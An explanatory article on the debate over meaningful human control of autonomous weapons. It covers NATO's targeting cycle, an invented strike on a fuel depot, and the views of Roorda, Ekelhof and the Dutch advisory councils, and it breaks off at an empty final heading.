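# Human control distributed across the military targeting cycle

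## What is the disagreement about where human control lies?

Human control over force is people's role in deciding what a weapon strikes, when, and with what effects. Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have argued about it in Geneva since 2014, because some weapons can carry out the last steps of an attack without a person. Almost all of them want people to keep control, but they disagree about where in the process people must exercise it. Some look for control at the moment of each attack, while others look for it across all the decisions that lead to the attack, from political guidance and orders on when soldiers may fire to the choice of weapon and launch time.

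### Autonomous weapons and the targeting cycle

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon system that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without a human carrying out those tasks. Because the definition is based on what the weapon does, it includes some fairly simple machines and excludes some sophisticated ones. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, pointed out in November 2026 that not every autonomous weapon uses artificial intelligence, and that a drone is not autonomous if a remote operator chooses the targets and decides to fire. Most official definitions are based on selecting and engaging targets, which people in the field call the critical functions. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces, uses the same two functions. Its definition also covers weapons that an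 operator can override, provided they need no further input to strike.

The Harpy, an Israeli drone that destroys itself in the strike, is a fielded example. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it searches for enemy radars and dives on one when it finds it. A recent version can circle for up to nine hours. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, counted the Harpy among deployed weapons that work without a human approving the specific target. The crew knows what kind of object the Harpy will hit and roughly where, but not which radar, exactly when, or who will be nearby.

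The American directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous only if its users intend it to engage individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. By that test, a crew that sends a Harpy after "enemy radars" has chosen a class of object rather than a target. Much of the dispute is about how much control people exercise by choosing a class, an area and a number of hours.

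The targeting cycle is the repeating process by which a force sets aims, develops and approves targets, matches weapons to them, strikes and assesses the result. American doctrine divides it into six phases, and the strike comes late, after people have made many choices about what the force may hit and how.

### The three rules of attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Three of its rules matter most for attacks, and a 2019 note by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons policy, summarises them.

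Distinction means that attackers may target only fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and an attacker who is in doubt about a person must treat that person as protected. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to check that a target is lawful, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and suspend or cancel an attack when the harm would be disproportionate.

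These rules give no formula for how much civilian harm is excessive, and lawyers and states weigh it differently. It is also unclear how much a single attack can include. According to the same 2019 note, most commentators accept that one attack can include several uses of force, weapons and targets. The more broadly "attack" is interpreted, the less a promise of human control over each attack guarantees.

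### Control over each attack

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a complaint about British doctrine. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence published a note on unmanned aircraft. It described a hypothetical drone that watches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who then authorises the attack. The ministry wrote that it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. It thought this would be lawful if the system could be shown to have assessed the legal principles properly, though it expected that to be very hard to achieve. In March 2013 a defence minister nevertheless assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control.

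Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published the next month, questioned the minister's promise. A promise of "human control" alone rules out no weapon, because a human always sets some of the parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. Article 36 called this level of control "clearly not sufficient" and asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks.

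Article 36 set out requirements for meaningful human control. The operator and others responsible for planning the attack need adequate information about the area, why a given object was identified as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there. A human operator has to start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several objects, but held that control is no longer meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each require their own timely assessment of the target, the surroundings and the likely effects.

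A Harpy crew meets part of this standard, because launching is a positive action and a commander can answer for it. But on a strict reading the crew lacks the information, because nobody knows at launch which radar the weapon will find or what will be around it. Article 36 was less categorical about weapons already in service, such as the guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. Defenders of those weapons argue that the operator keeps control by understanding the sensor and by limiting where and for how long it is switched on. Article 36 objected that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set these limits so that they amount to control over the individual attack. That objection leaves some room for control through limits set beforehand, more than the slogan suggests.

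At the first Geneva meeting of states on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported requiring human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Human Rights Watch (2016) wrote that humans should control the selection and engagement of targets in individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". On this engagement-centred view, people must exercise that control at the time of each attack. Having a person at the controls is not enough, and Article 36 (2015) wrote in a briefing for British parliamentarians that meaningful control has to be more than someone pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

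UNIDIR noted as early as 2014 that people were speaking of meaningful human control without saying what was to be controlled, which could be the weapon, its critical functions or the individual attack. Article 36 (2016) also noted that different actors were using its phrase in different ways. Two governments can therefore both endorse meaningful human control but disagree about whether a Harpy is acceptable.

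### The American wording

The United States has used another phrase since 2012. The Pentagon's directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". UNIDIR thought "judgment" a more passive word than "control", and the two do differ, because a commander can use judgment in deciding to send a weapon without controlling it afterwards. "The use of force" is also broader than "individual attacks", as it could mean one strike or a month of them, and "appropriate" allows the level of judgment to vary.

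The directive backs its wording with specific requirements. The armed services must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator, and if it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Exemptions from this approval include defences against sudden or massed attacks on bases and ships, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire only at materiel. The directive does not require a person to approve each target. Most of the human involvement it provides for comes well before an engagement, in design, testing, training and orders.

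Critics find the American phrase about human judgment too vague to hold anyone to. Human Rights Watch (2023) granted that it recognises the value of human judgment, but called the new edition of the directive a missed opportunity to clarify the old one's ambiguities. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase was unchanged in the revision and had been a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. The phrase may not remain in the next revision. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, a presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

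In Geneva the two vocabularies have partly merged. The Group of Governmental Experts, the body of states that has discussed autonomous weapons there since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, negotiated in 2025 over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allows the form and timing of control to vary with the situation. By the time of the convention's review conference in November 2026, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument. Anews reported that the conference extended their mandate through 2027 and 2028 and left open whether the result will be legally binding. States can still read the shared language as requiring control at each engagement or as permitting control somewhere else.

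### Three claims inside the distributed view

The distributed view is that people exercise control through decisions across the whole targeting cycle. The best-known version comes from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, and some governments' policies tend toward a similar position. But the term covers three claims that need different kinds of evidence.

The descriptive claim is that people shape the use of force through many upstream decisions, which they make before a weapon is launched or activated and which affect what it may strike. UNIDIR's 2014 list of such decisions includes collecting intelligence, analysing the context, identifying targets, judging whether an attack would be discriminate and proportionate, and deciding to attack. Evidence about how armed forces work can support or weaken this claim. It would be seriously weakened if many of those decisions existed only on paper, with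 officers signing whatever reaches them.

The sufficiency claim is that upstream decisions can be enough, without control at engagement. UNIDIR recorded an early form of it, in which some people argue that humans exercise sufficient control by designing a system well and making sure that it works reliably and predictably, even if no one takes part in each decision to attack. The claim is about what people ought to require, so facts about military procedure can't settle it alone, but it assumes that planners can foresee well enough what the weapon will do. UNIDIR objected that a weapon's actions can be predictable even when their results are not. A Harpy that dives on a radar as its designers intended may still hit something nobody expected, because of what has moved next to the radar since the launch. Limits on area and time reduce that risk, but UNIDIR wondered how well a time limit would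 hold if a force could reactivate the weapon whenever the period ran out.

The scrutiny claim is that lawyers, investigators and governments should examine every stage of the cycle, not only the engagement. This would not weaken control at the engagement. Even where a pilot looked at the target and fired by hand, they would also examine a badly made collateral damage estimate (the forecast, before a strike, of the harm it may do to civilians), or decision-support software that proposes targets while a human formally decides. Supporters of the engagement-centred view have good reason to welcome this. Article 36's demand for information already extends to the people who plan an attack, and checking whether an operator is doing more than obeying a computer requires looking at how the target got onto the screen.

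The claim that human decisions across the targeting cycle provide enough control depends on the claim that people really make those decisions. But the second claim can be true even if the first is false. People may make hundreds of decisions before a launch, and those decisions may still come too early, or be too general, to settle whether a particular strike is lawful. The NGO Article 36 reasoned in much this way in 2013, when it accepted that humans always set some parameters but denied that this was sufficient.

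Suppose a military lawyer is advising on a Harpy mission. Over two days the staff has picked a search area, confirmed that the enemy keeps air-defence radars there, checked the traffic on the nearby road and cut the flight to four hours. She agrees that these decisions largely determine what the weapon can hit, which is the descriptive claim. She also wants a record of each decision so that a later inquiry can check how old the intelligence was and who approved the area, which is the scrutiny claim. But she objects to the launch because the enemy might park a mobile radar beside a clinic in the third hour, and nobody would be able to see it and call the weapon off. She wants a person to look at the target before the weapon dives, so she can consistently accept the first two claims and reject the sufficiency claim.

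A colleague who accepts the sufficiency claim could reply that the staff had thought of this and therefore chose a short flight over nearly empty country. Even if the two of them agree about everything the staff did, they disagree about whether a careful enough forecast can take the place of someone watching.

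## What do people decide at each stage of the targeting cycle?

A staff that picks a search area and flight time for a Harpy follows a written procedure, which is much the same across Western armed forces. NATO's version is *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (AJP-3.9, 2021). It guides strikes by a joint force, which combines land, sea, air and special forces. It doesn't cover close combat or self-defence, so a platoon returning fire from a tree line doesn't go through the stages described below.

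*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018), which draws on targeting courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners, reports that staffs often run the targeting cycle's six phases at the same time or go back to earlier ones, although doctrine presents them as a sequence. Officers also have to adapt the doctrine to each operation. Because doctrine describes what officers should do, it is weaker evidence of what they do under pressure.

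Writers on autonomous weapons have relied on different editions of NATO's targeting doctrine. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) used the 2008 text. Ekelhof wrote when *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (NATO, 2016) was in force, and the 2021 text replaced it. GlobalSpec's commercial catalogue of standards lists the 2021 text as the most current (*Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, 2021). The American counterpart is Joint Publication 3-60, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) revised in September 2018. The six phases remained through these revisions. In 2021, NATO added a chapter on intelligence and removed a check called vetting.

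### Before the cycle starts

Governments make the first decisions through the North Atlantic Council, where every member state has a representative. The council decides that NATO will intervene and issues a directive that starts formal planning. It sets the operation's aims, desired end state and any limits. According to Ekelhof, this guidance mixes diplomatic, economic and military considerations and is often very broad and vague. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, the general who commands NATO's operations, works with his headquarters to turn the guidance into an operation plan, which the council also approves.

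The council's most concrete decision is which target sets to approve. A target set is a broad group of things that share a function, such as air defence forces, electric power, the petroleum industry, or military supply and storage. The supreme commander proposes the sets, NATO's Military Committee endorses them and the council approves them. A commander who later wants to strike something outside them must send the request back up the chain. The decision therefore rules out whole classes of object, but it does not make any single object in an approved set lawful to hit, because the sets include both civilian and military facilities. Staff must establish later which of them are military objectives.

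The council also approves the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where and against whom the military may use force. NATO allows its targeting guidance to be stricter than the law of war but never looser. For example, the council could forbid a lawful attack on a bridge that it wanted to keep for refugees. Each country can then add limits for its own forces, and its officer at the headquarters can keep its aircraft out of a strike that everybody else has approved.

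### Phase 1: objectives and guidance

The commander of the joint task force, who runs the operation, turns the political aims into measurable military objectives. "Stop the invasion" might become "halt two armoured brigades east of the river within ten days". The commander works out these objectives with the subordinate air, land, sea and special forces commanders, known as component commanders.

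This stage produces the targeting annex of the operation plan, which sets out who may approve which strikes, how staff must identify a target and estimate collateral damage, and which sensitive targets need approval from a higher authority. The commander also gives initial guidance on what no one may strike.

These decisions fix the purpose that every later target must serve, so staff should drop even a lawful target if it does nothing for the objectives. That only works if people keep the objectives in mind and the objectives are clear, since a vague one excludes very little. Ekelhof quoted a warning from US Air Force doctrine that officers absorbed in the daily routine can slide into "blind target servicing", working through targets with no strategy behind them.

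### Phase 2: target development

Target development narrows a broad set of possible targets to particular objects. Ekelhof divided it into five functions (analysis, vetting, validation, nomination and prioritisation) but added that staffs can't easily separate them in practice. She estimated that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 percent of all targeting work. Decision-support software first became established in their branches.

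Analysts first study how the parts of an enemy system, such as an air defence network or a supply chain, depend on one another, and look for the part whose loss would matter most. Ekelhof gives the example of an oil refinery, where a bomb on the wrong point could start a large fire, endanger people nearby and wreck the plant beyond repair, so the analysts need someone who knows refineries. For each target, they build a folder that describes the target and records its identity, location, function and significance.

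This can take many months, so it should begin in peacetime. Ekelhof noted that governments find it politically awkward to analyse targets in a country they are not fighting, and a Pentagon analyst told her that NATO started far too late to be ready for a surprise invasion. By 2021 NATO had set up a Centralised Targeting Capacity at the British air base of Molesworth to prepare target material before a crisis.

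Vetting is the check that the intelligence is correct and that the target does what analysts believe it does. Analysis takes so long that a correct target folder can go out of date before anyone uses it. NATO dropped the term in 2021 because it regards vetting as a national responsibility. It kept a similar check called quality control, which intelligence staff coordinate at least one command level above the task force. Nations may also run their own checks before they nominate targets. An investigator who wants to know who confirmed a building's function may therefore have to ask a national ministry.

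Lawyers join the process at validation, when a board under the task force commander or a deputy reviews each candidate target with operations, intelligence and legal staff. They check that the target serves the commander's objectives, that attacking it would comply with international law and the rules of engagement, and that the sources are credible. They also consider how much collateral damage is likely, whether the target is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would happen if they did not attack it.

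The allies don't agree on every test the board applies, so two allied lawyers could give different advice on the same target folder. NATO's text contains a presumption that, in case of doubt, a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action. The United States recorded a reservation denying that customary law contains this presumption. Germany objected to the passage on dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and the military, because it considers them military objectives by definition.

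The board puts each validated target on the joint target list, from which the force may choose. Valid targets that need special conditions go on a restricted list, which records the limits on each target and who may lift them. For example, the commander might forbid daytime attacks on a target. The component commanders then nominate the targets they want struck.

The no-strike list holds objects that the law or NATO policy protects, such as a working hospital. If the council or the supreme commander listed an object, a force must get approval to remove it from the list before attacking it, unless the force is acting lawfully in self-defence. NATO gives the example of a church that the enemy uses only to store weapons. Ekelhof described the no-strike list as a subset of the joint target list, whereas NATO now draws it from a database of everything in its area of interest. The Joint Chiefs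 of Staff also added a passage to clarify how the two kinds of list relate. The law protects a clinic even if nobody has listed it, but a planner who checks only the list will miss a clinic that opened too recently to be on it.

Prioritisation produces the joint prioritised target list. A coordination board compares the nominations, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends each one, perhaps for lack of intelligence. NATO defines this list as a formal order to the component commanders to engage the targets on it. Ekelhof treated the list as the product of phase 2. Under the 2021 text, the staff drafts it in phase 3 and the commander approves it in phase 4, after analysts have compared weapons and estimated the harm.

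### Phase 3: weapons and the collateral damage estimate

In capabilities analysis, specialists work out which weapons, and how many, would produce the effect the commander wants. They also consider ways to achieve it without force, such as jamming a radar. The staff only recommends, but its analysis rules out many options. Roorda explained that staff reject a weapon for a given target, including one that finds targets without direct human input, if it can't achieve the effect or meet the legal and operational standards. The staff would consider a Harpy as one option among several and would have to judge whether it suited the area and the time.

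Analysts make the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of civilian harm, mainly in this phase. NATO has no method of its own and uses the American one. A certified analyst checks the target's location and its distance from anything non-military, then models a particular weapon, method of attack and time of day. If the forecast is too high, planners can try a smaller bomb or a night attack and run the estimate again. The casualty figures rely on population density tables rather than a count of the people in nearby buildings.

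The council authorises a level of collateral damage for each operation. The task force commander receives some of that authority and may pass lower limits down. If a strike's estimated collateral damage exceeds the commander's limit, the decision moves up to the supreme commander's headquarters or higher.

A collateral damage estimate does not settle whether the harm is lawful. NATO requires the commander to judge proportionality for each target, even when the expected harm is within the approved level. The estimation method also has gaps. NATO depends on member states for technical data about their weapons, and not every ally has the necessary computer models. Some chemical, nuclear and industrial sites require expertise that a task force's analysts may not have.

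### Phase 4: the commander's decision and assignment

The task force commander now gives final approval to the prioritised list and assigns each target to a component. The air commander may have to strike a target that the land commander nominated. Legal and operational advisers give their last formal advice at this level. NATO wants written records of the decisions and the advice, especially in this phase and phase 2.

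In theory the commander chooses a target and then matches a weapon to it. Roorda pointed out that when weapons are scarce, staffs often choose targets to suit the weapons they have. The commander also decides how much freedom to give the unit that will carry out the attack. A trusted unit may get loose instructions, while another may get a fixed time and a single aim point.

### Phase 5: planning and execution

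The component commander's staff writes the orders, such as the daily order that tells each air unit what to fly and when. The unit then repeats the earlier phases in finer detail. Its planners work out the direction of attack, the spread of fragments, the risk of secondary explosions and the habits of civilians nearby. Another commander approves the mission.

Officers know the execution itself by the names of its steps:

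1. Find: sensor operators detect something and staff decide whether it deserves attention.
2. Fix: specialists identify it, measure its exact position and judge how long they have.
3. Track: operators keep watching it, and the civilians around it, so that they don't lose the identification.
4. Target: staff check the remaining restrictions and choose a weapon, and whoever holds engagement authority gives final approval.
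5. Engage: a crew or operator strikes while others monitor the area.
6. Assess: analysts establish what the strike did.

The 2021 text adds a step, "exploit", before the last one, for follow-up opportunities. An autonomous weapon performs steps in the middle of this list. Ekelhof argued that the debate about such weapons concentrates on this phase, although target selection begins long before it.

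Approval doesn't end the duty of precaution, so a crew that learns something new may still have to cancel. How long people can act on this duty depends on the weapon. Roorda proposed looking for the moment after which people can no longer influence the violence. For a sniper, it is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight, it comes when redirection stops being feasible. For a platform that finds and attacks tanks in an area by itself, it comes when the platform leaves, as it does for the Harpy crew.

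### Phase 6: assessment

After a strike, intelligence staff estimate the physical damage and how it affected the enemy's system, operations staff judge how the munitions performed, and certified analysts document the collateral damage. They recommend whether to strike again, take the target off the list or deal with unwanted consequences. The commander uses the results to adjust objectives, which starts the next cycle.

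Decisions made during assessment come too late to change the strike, but they can correct the assumptions behind the next one. Ekelhof warned that collateral damage is not always visible from the air and that finding it may require people on the ground. NATO now requires assessment to include a way of tracking civilian casualties. If no one can reach the site, an error in the original estimate may be repeated in the next strike.

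### A planned strike on a fuel depot

In an invented case, a NATO force is defending a member state, and the council has approved military supply and storage as a target set. The task force commander wants to halt two armoured brigades within ten days. Analysts tracing the brigades' fuel find that most of it passes through one depot outside a town. The depot has six storage tanks, a railway siding, a row of loading bays for lorries and a small pump house. The analysts work out that the pump house fills every lorry, so destroying it would keep the fuel at the depot. The tanks look like the more obvious target, but burning them would send smoke over the town for days.

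The officers in charge of quality control return the folder because its newest photograph is nine days old. New photographs show civilian lorries at the bays on weekday mornings. The legal adviser asks how much of the fuel goes to the army, and the analysts estimate four-fifths. The validation board accepts the depot as a military objective and places it on the restricted list, on the condition that crews attack only the pump house and only between midnight and four.

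Weapons specialists recommend two small laser-guided bombs. The collateral damage analyst models a night attack and forecasts harm to one or two night workers, which is within the task force commander's limit. The commander still has to weigh those lives against stopping the brigades' fuel. The commander approves the strike, and the air commander's staff sets it for 02:30 on Thursday, with an approach over open fields.

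The crew takes off with coordinates, a photograph, a time and the two conditions. Other people have already made most of the important decisions about the strike.

| Matter | What the crew can know | What the crew can change |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the depot supplies the brigades | Only what the briefing officer told them | Nothing in flight, though they can raise a doubt |
| Whether this is the right building | Whether the camera image matches the photograph | They can hold fire if it doesn't |
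| People inside the pump house | Only the forecast | Nothing, unless they see people enter |
| People and vehicles outside | What the infrared camera shows, but rarely who they are | They can wait or cancel |
| Type of bomb | Exactly what they carry | They can drop fewer, but can't swap them |
| Where the bomb lands after release | They can watch it fall | They can steer it into a field for some seconds, then nothing |

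At 02:30 the camera shows five unexpected lorries at the bays. The crew can't tell whether soldiers or civilians are driving them, or how that should affect the approved plan. They report the lorries, and the controller tells them to circle. The lorries leave after 15 minutes and the crew releases the bombs. The planners' time limit had already kept the strike away from the morning queue, which the crew knew about only from the briefing. The crew dealt with the lorries, which the planners could not have foreseen.

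A cruise missile that no one could redirect would have hit the pump house with the lorries still there. Most people would not call that missile autonomous, because a human chose the building. People lose the chance to check the target before impact as much because of flight time and poor communications as because of who, or what, selects the target. But a weapon that searches for its own target adds uncertainty about what it will hit, whereas the missile can only go to the pump house.

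By morning, photographs show the pump house in ruins. A local news site reports that a watchman died, which the photographs can't confirm, and staff enter the report in the casualty record. Six days later, the lorries are loading from portable pumps, and staff recommend another strike. NATO requires a new assessment of collateral damage before any repeat strike, so the depot goes through the targeting cycle again.

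### The same depot in forty-five minutes

Dynamic targeting means striking targets found too late for the full planning process. NATO normally uses it for the current day's operations. Roorda distinguished a target that staff have fully developed, such as a particular vehicle at a known place, from one that only belongs to an approved type. For the second kind, someone has to gather more data and nominate the individual target before a crew may engage it. A crew that launches a Harpy against "enemy radars" leaves this step to the weapon.

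Suppose the analysts never found the depot. At 14:10 on the sixth day, a drone crew looking for artillery sees tanks and fuel lorries crowded at the loading bays. An intelligence officer thinks the vehicles will leave in about forty-five minutes.

A duty officer confirms that the depot falls within an approved target set, that the rules of engagement allow the attack and that the site is not on the no-strike list. This takes a few minutes, because the council and the commander set these limits weeks ago.

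Most of phase 2 is reduced to a conversation. The officers infer that a depot refuelling tanks must supply the army, rather than tracing the fuel system. Quality control and validation merge, since the same few people judge both whether the picture is right and whether the attack is lawful, with a legal adviser on hand. There is no target folder for a higher headquarters to review. To prioritise, the officers decide whether to divert an aircraft already on its way to bomb a bridge, which would leave the bridge standing for now.

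Phases 3 and 4 merge into the "target" step of the execution sequence. The only weapons to choose from are the two large bombs that the aircraft is carrying for the bridge. The collateral damage analyst makes a quick estimate with daytime figures, which is higher than the night-time estimate. If it exceeds the limit of the officer who holds engagement authority, that officer must call the task force commander while the lorries keep loading. The crew gets its briefing by radio and still has the duty to cancel.

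The hurried version's one advantage is that the officers are watching the depot live, while the planners of the night attack began with a nine-day-old photograph. But half an hour of video won't show the officers that civilians load there every weekday morning, and they are unlikely to notice that the pump house is the part that matters. A longer process might have avoided destroying the tanks and polluting the town's air.

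NATO tries to save time by making more decisions in advance. For time-sensitive targets, the most urgent kind, the commander prepares a table showing who may approve each type of strike, which rule of engagement applies, how much collateral damage is acceptable and how staff must confirm the target's identity. The commander may accept more risk for these targets, within the law. In NATO's sample table, a component commander may approve a strike on a dangerous air defence missile, but only the task force commander may approve one on a loaded ballistic missile launcher. A strike on hostile political leaders needs the supreme commander's approval. Staff can also take "on-call" targets through the full process in advance, to be struck when the moment comes.

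The number of strikes that get the full process therefore depends on how much work staff did beforehand. Ekelhof warned that a force without peacetime analysis could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks and spend the rest of the campaign reacting. NATO uses the term combat engagement for fights too immediate for either the full process or dynamic targeting, where units don't need approval for each attack. When a tank crew meets an enemy column at a crossroads, earlier decisions affect the attack mainly through the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the order that sent them there.

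## Who argues that control lies in the whole process, and how good is the argument?

The evidence for the distributed view comes from NATO's procedure, in which people make many decisions before anyone launches a weapon. After 2014, while diplomats in Geneva concentrated on what a weapon does once it is in the air, a few researchers with Dutch ties used this evidence to argue that control lies in the whole process. Several governments then offered their own versions of the argument. Some proponents hold only that people should look at the whole process, while others hold that good planning can substitute for a person at the strike.

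### Roorda's central decision

Roorda argued in 2015 that the law of war makes people, not weapons, responsible for distinguishing fighters from civilians and weighing civilian deaths against military gain. He thought the word "autonomous" had misled people into picturing the weapon as a soldier and demanding that it make these judgements itself. In his view, legality depends on the result of an attack, whether that result comes from the weapon's capabilities or the commander's care. On this reading, a weapon that recognises only the shape of a tank could be lawful in a stretch of desert where no other tracked vehicles ever go.

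Someone still has to decide that the desert is empty enough. Roorda's name for the last decision that can still affect the outcome, such as the launch of a Harpy, was the central decision. Whoever makes it has to be convinced that the effects will stay within the law and the orders, and that depends on what they know about five things:

- the situation at that moment
- how the weapon will work and what effects it will have
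- how the situation may change before the weapon takes effect
- how accurate the intelligence is
- what the law and the orders require

A commander who isn't convinced should postpone the decision or cancel it. Planners can also remove some of the doubt by shrinking the area or sealing it off, shortening the mission, choosing targets that resemble nothing civilian nearby, warning people to leave, or testing and reprogramming the weapon. Roorda concluded that people keep control as long as they make this decision well. He thought that critics who described the human as "out of the loop" defined the loop very narrowly, leaving out all the planning. A weapon would be truly autonomous only if machines took over everything from setting the goals onward, which he found disturbing but unrealistic.

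Roorda also noticed that, paradoxically, commanders may want to restrict a weapon more tightly the more sophisticated it is, because they may understand less about how it will respond. He proposed adding restrictions until that doubt is small enough. But armed forces buy sophisticated weapons to use them in complicated places, so commanders will always have a reason to relax those restrictions. Roorda's method works best for simple weapons in empty places, where people worried least.

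He saw little value in the phrase "meaningful human control". He thought its usual elements were already necessary for the lawful use of any weapon, so the concept should guide standards for operators and not be used to ban a technology.

### The Dutch "wider loop"

In the same year, two councils that advise the Dutch government, one on international affairs and one on international law, reported on autonomous weapons. They kept the phrase "meaningful human control", which Roorda thought redundant, but changed where it applied. Their position became known as the "wider loop". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) described it in a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars. In their description, human commanders exercise meaningful human control at the planning stage of the targeting process. Amoroso and Tamburrini called the approach overly permissive.

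Ekelhof quoted the Dutch government's position that meaningful human control is required "in the deployment of autonomous weapon systems". Because the requirement applies to deployment, a government can meet it by deciding carefully to launch, even if nobody chooses or sees the particular target.

### Ekelhof's fieldwork

The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned the research behind Ekelhof's 2018 article. She attended courses and exercises, took part in wargames, and spoke to more than fifty practitioners from several countries, including planners, intelligence officers, weapons specialists, commanders and legal advisers. The Dutch defence ministry cleared the article for release, and the interviewees' names remain confidential.

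Few outsiders have had this kind of access, which makes her account better evidence than doctrine alone. But officers on courses and exercises are practising doing things properly, so her fieldwork is strong evidence of how the process should run and where practitioners expect trouble, but much weaker evidence of how often people skip steps in a war.

In 2016 the International Committee of the Red Cross introduced the term "critical functions" to describe what the weapon itself does, and diplomats then discussed selection as something that happens when a sensor picks out an object. Ekelhof's central claim is that a targeting staff does most of its selection during target development, weeks or months earlier and often before anybody has thought about a weapon. She argued that the debate should therefore be about autonomous targeting, including software that never fires anything.

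Ekelhof's main example was Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up to automate the analysis of drone video. Each video feed needed at least three technicians, and they could process only 10 to 15 percent of the material. Analysts spent 80 percent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into a spreadsheet. Software could take over these chores. It would also determine which images an officer sees and which people are given labels such as "combatant", and Ekelhof thought that this could shape the target list at least as much as a weapon's sensor does.

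She had some evidence that the wider process affects civilians. The Center for Naval Analyses, an American research institute, studied operational data from drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan and concluded that reducing civilian casualties depends on the entire process, including planning and training, and not just on the aircraft. This finding supports scrutinizing every stage, but it doesn't show that good early stages make a check at the strike unnecessary, because people piloted the drones and could still hold fire.

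Ekelhof excluded ship-defence guns such as the American Phalanx, Patriot missile batteries and Israel's Iron Dome, because a force defending itself doesn't go through an elaborate targeting process. These systems can search for, track and engage incoming threats without a person choosing each one. She also wrote mainly about planned strikes, though she thought that much of her analysis applied to hurried ones. Her argument therefore doesn't cover some of the best-established weapons that fire on their own, and anyone who wants to justify them needs other grounds, such as the operator's supervision. The same would be true of an autonomous drone that an infantry platoon launches in a firefight.

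Ekelhof's work includes a warning about autonomous weapons that readers who consider her an optimist have missed. Each person or machine in the targeting process limits what those after it can decide, so software used early can take choices away from everyone who follows. Responsibility may shift to superiors or developers, or end up with nobody. She wrote in 2018 that no state had dealt with these problems comprehensively, and she feared that in a major war states would drop the limits they had set themselves. The result could be an "unacceptable loss" of human control. She thought people could prevent this if they built a framework for keeping control as they adopted the technology.

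### Adding levels and designers

Ekelhof then tried to show diplomats how the process works. In April 2018 she moderated a session in Geneva on what they could learn from military doctrine, as Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* (2018) reported. UNIDIR later published an infographic by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (2020). It maps the decisions made at the strategic level (governments and alliances), the operational level (the headquarters that runs a campaign) and the tactical level (the units that carry out attacks). It was designed to show how decisions at one level influence those at another, and to set out legal considerations for the people who make them.

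The infographic helps a diplomat ask who decided what, but it doesn't specify how much human decision-making is enough. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli noted that most states agree human control should mean more than just being able to abort an attack at the last moment, which rules out one very weak standard.

A three-part series in the journal *International Law Studies* in 2025 extended the argument to the people who build weapons. *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, the author's summary in Just Security, describes human control as a series of judgments by designers, commanders and operators.

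Designers choose the training data, the learning method and the operator's screen. Unrepresentative data can make a system repeatedly misidentify the same kind of object, and a poorly designed screen can push operators towards one answer. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, where and for how long it may operate, and which kinds of military objective it may attack. Operators guide and observe the system, and stop an engagement when something goes wrong.

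The author gave operators the smallest share and wrote that in some ways they have "the least amount of 'control'". Machines may work too fast for them, long watches wear down their attention, and people tend to trust what a computer recommends. An override button may then be largely symbolic. This is a fair objection to the view that putting a person in front of a screen is enough. But designers work years before the war and know nothing about the village where the weapon will be used, and the author acknowledged that commanders rarely know completely how the system will perform. Each group is supposed to make up for what the others don't know, which works only if information passes between them.

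The series is more demanding than the 2015 version of the argument. Its author warned against assuming that human control exists when in practice it may not, and wanted states to specify who exercises judgment, and where and when.

### The argument in steps

None of these writers set the case out as a formal proof, but it can be reconstructed like this:

1. People decide most of what determines a strike (its purpose, its target, its weapon and its limits) before anyone uses the weapon.
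2. The person who releases an ordinary weapon often checks very little, and most people still regard such strikes as under human control.
3. So the control that people already accept comes from the whole organisation and not from the last person in line.
4. An autonomous weapon can go through the same process, with the same kinds of decision before launch.
5. So its use can be under human control even if nobody chooses the target at the time of the strike.

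Ekelhof argued for the first three steps but was guarded about the last two. She thought that meaningful human control might still help to set the threshold for acceptable conduct, if people apply it to the whole organisation. Roorda argued for the conclusion too, provided that whoever launches the weapon has good reason to expect lawful effects. Critics who attack Ekelhof for the conclusion are often responding to Roorda's argument rather than hers.

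NATO's doctrine and Ekelhof's interviews support the opening claim better for planned strikes than for hurried ones. The argument depends most on its comparison with weapons already in use.

### A bomb that nobody watches

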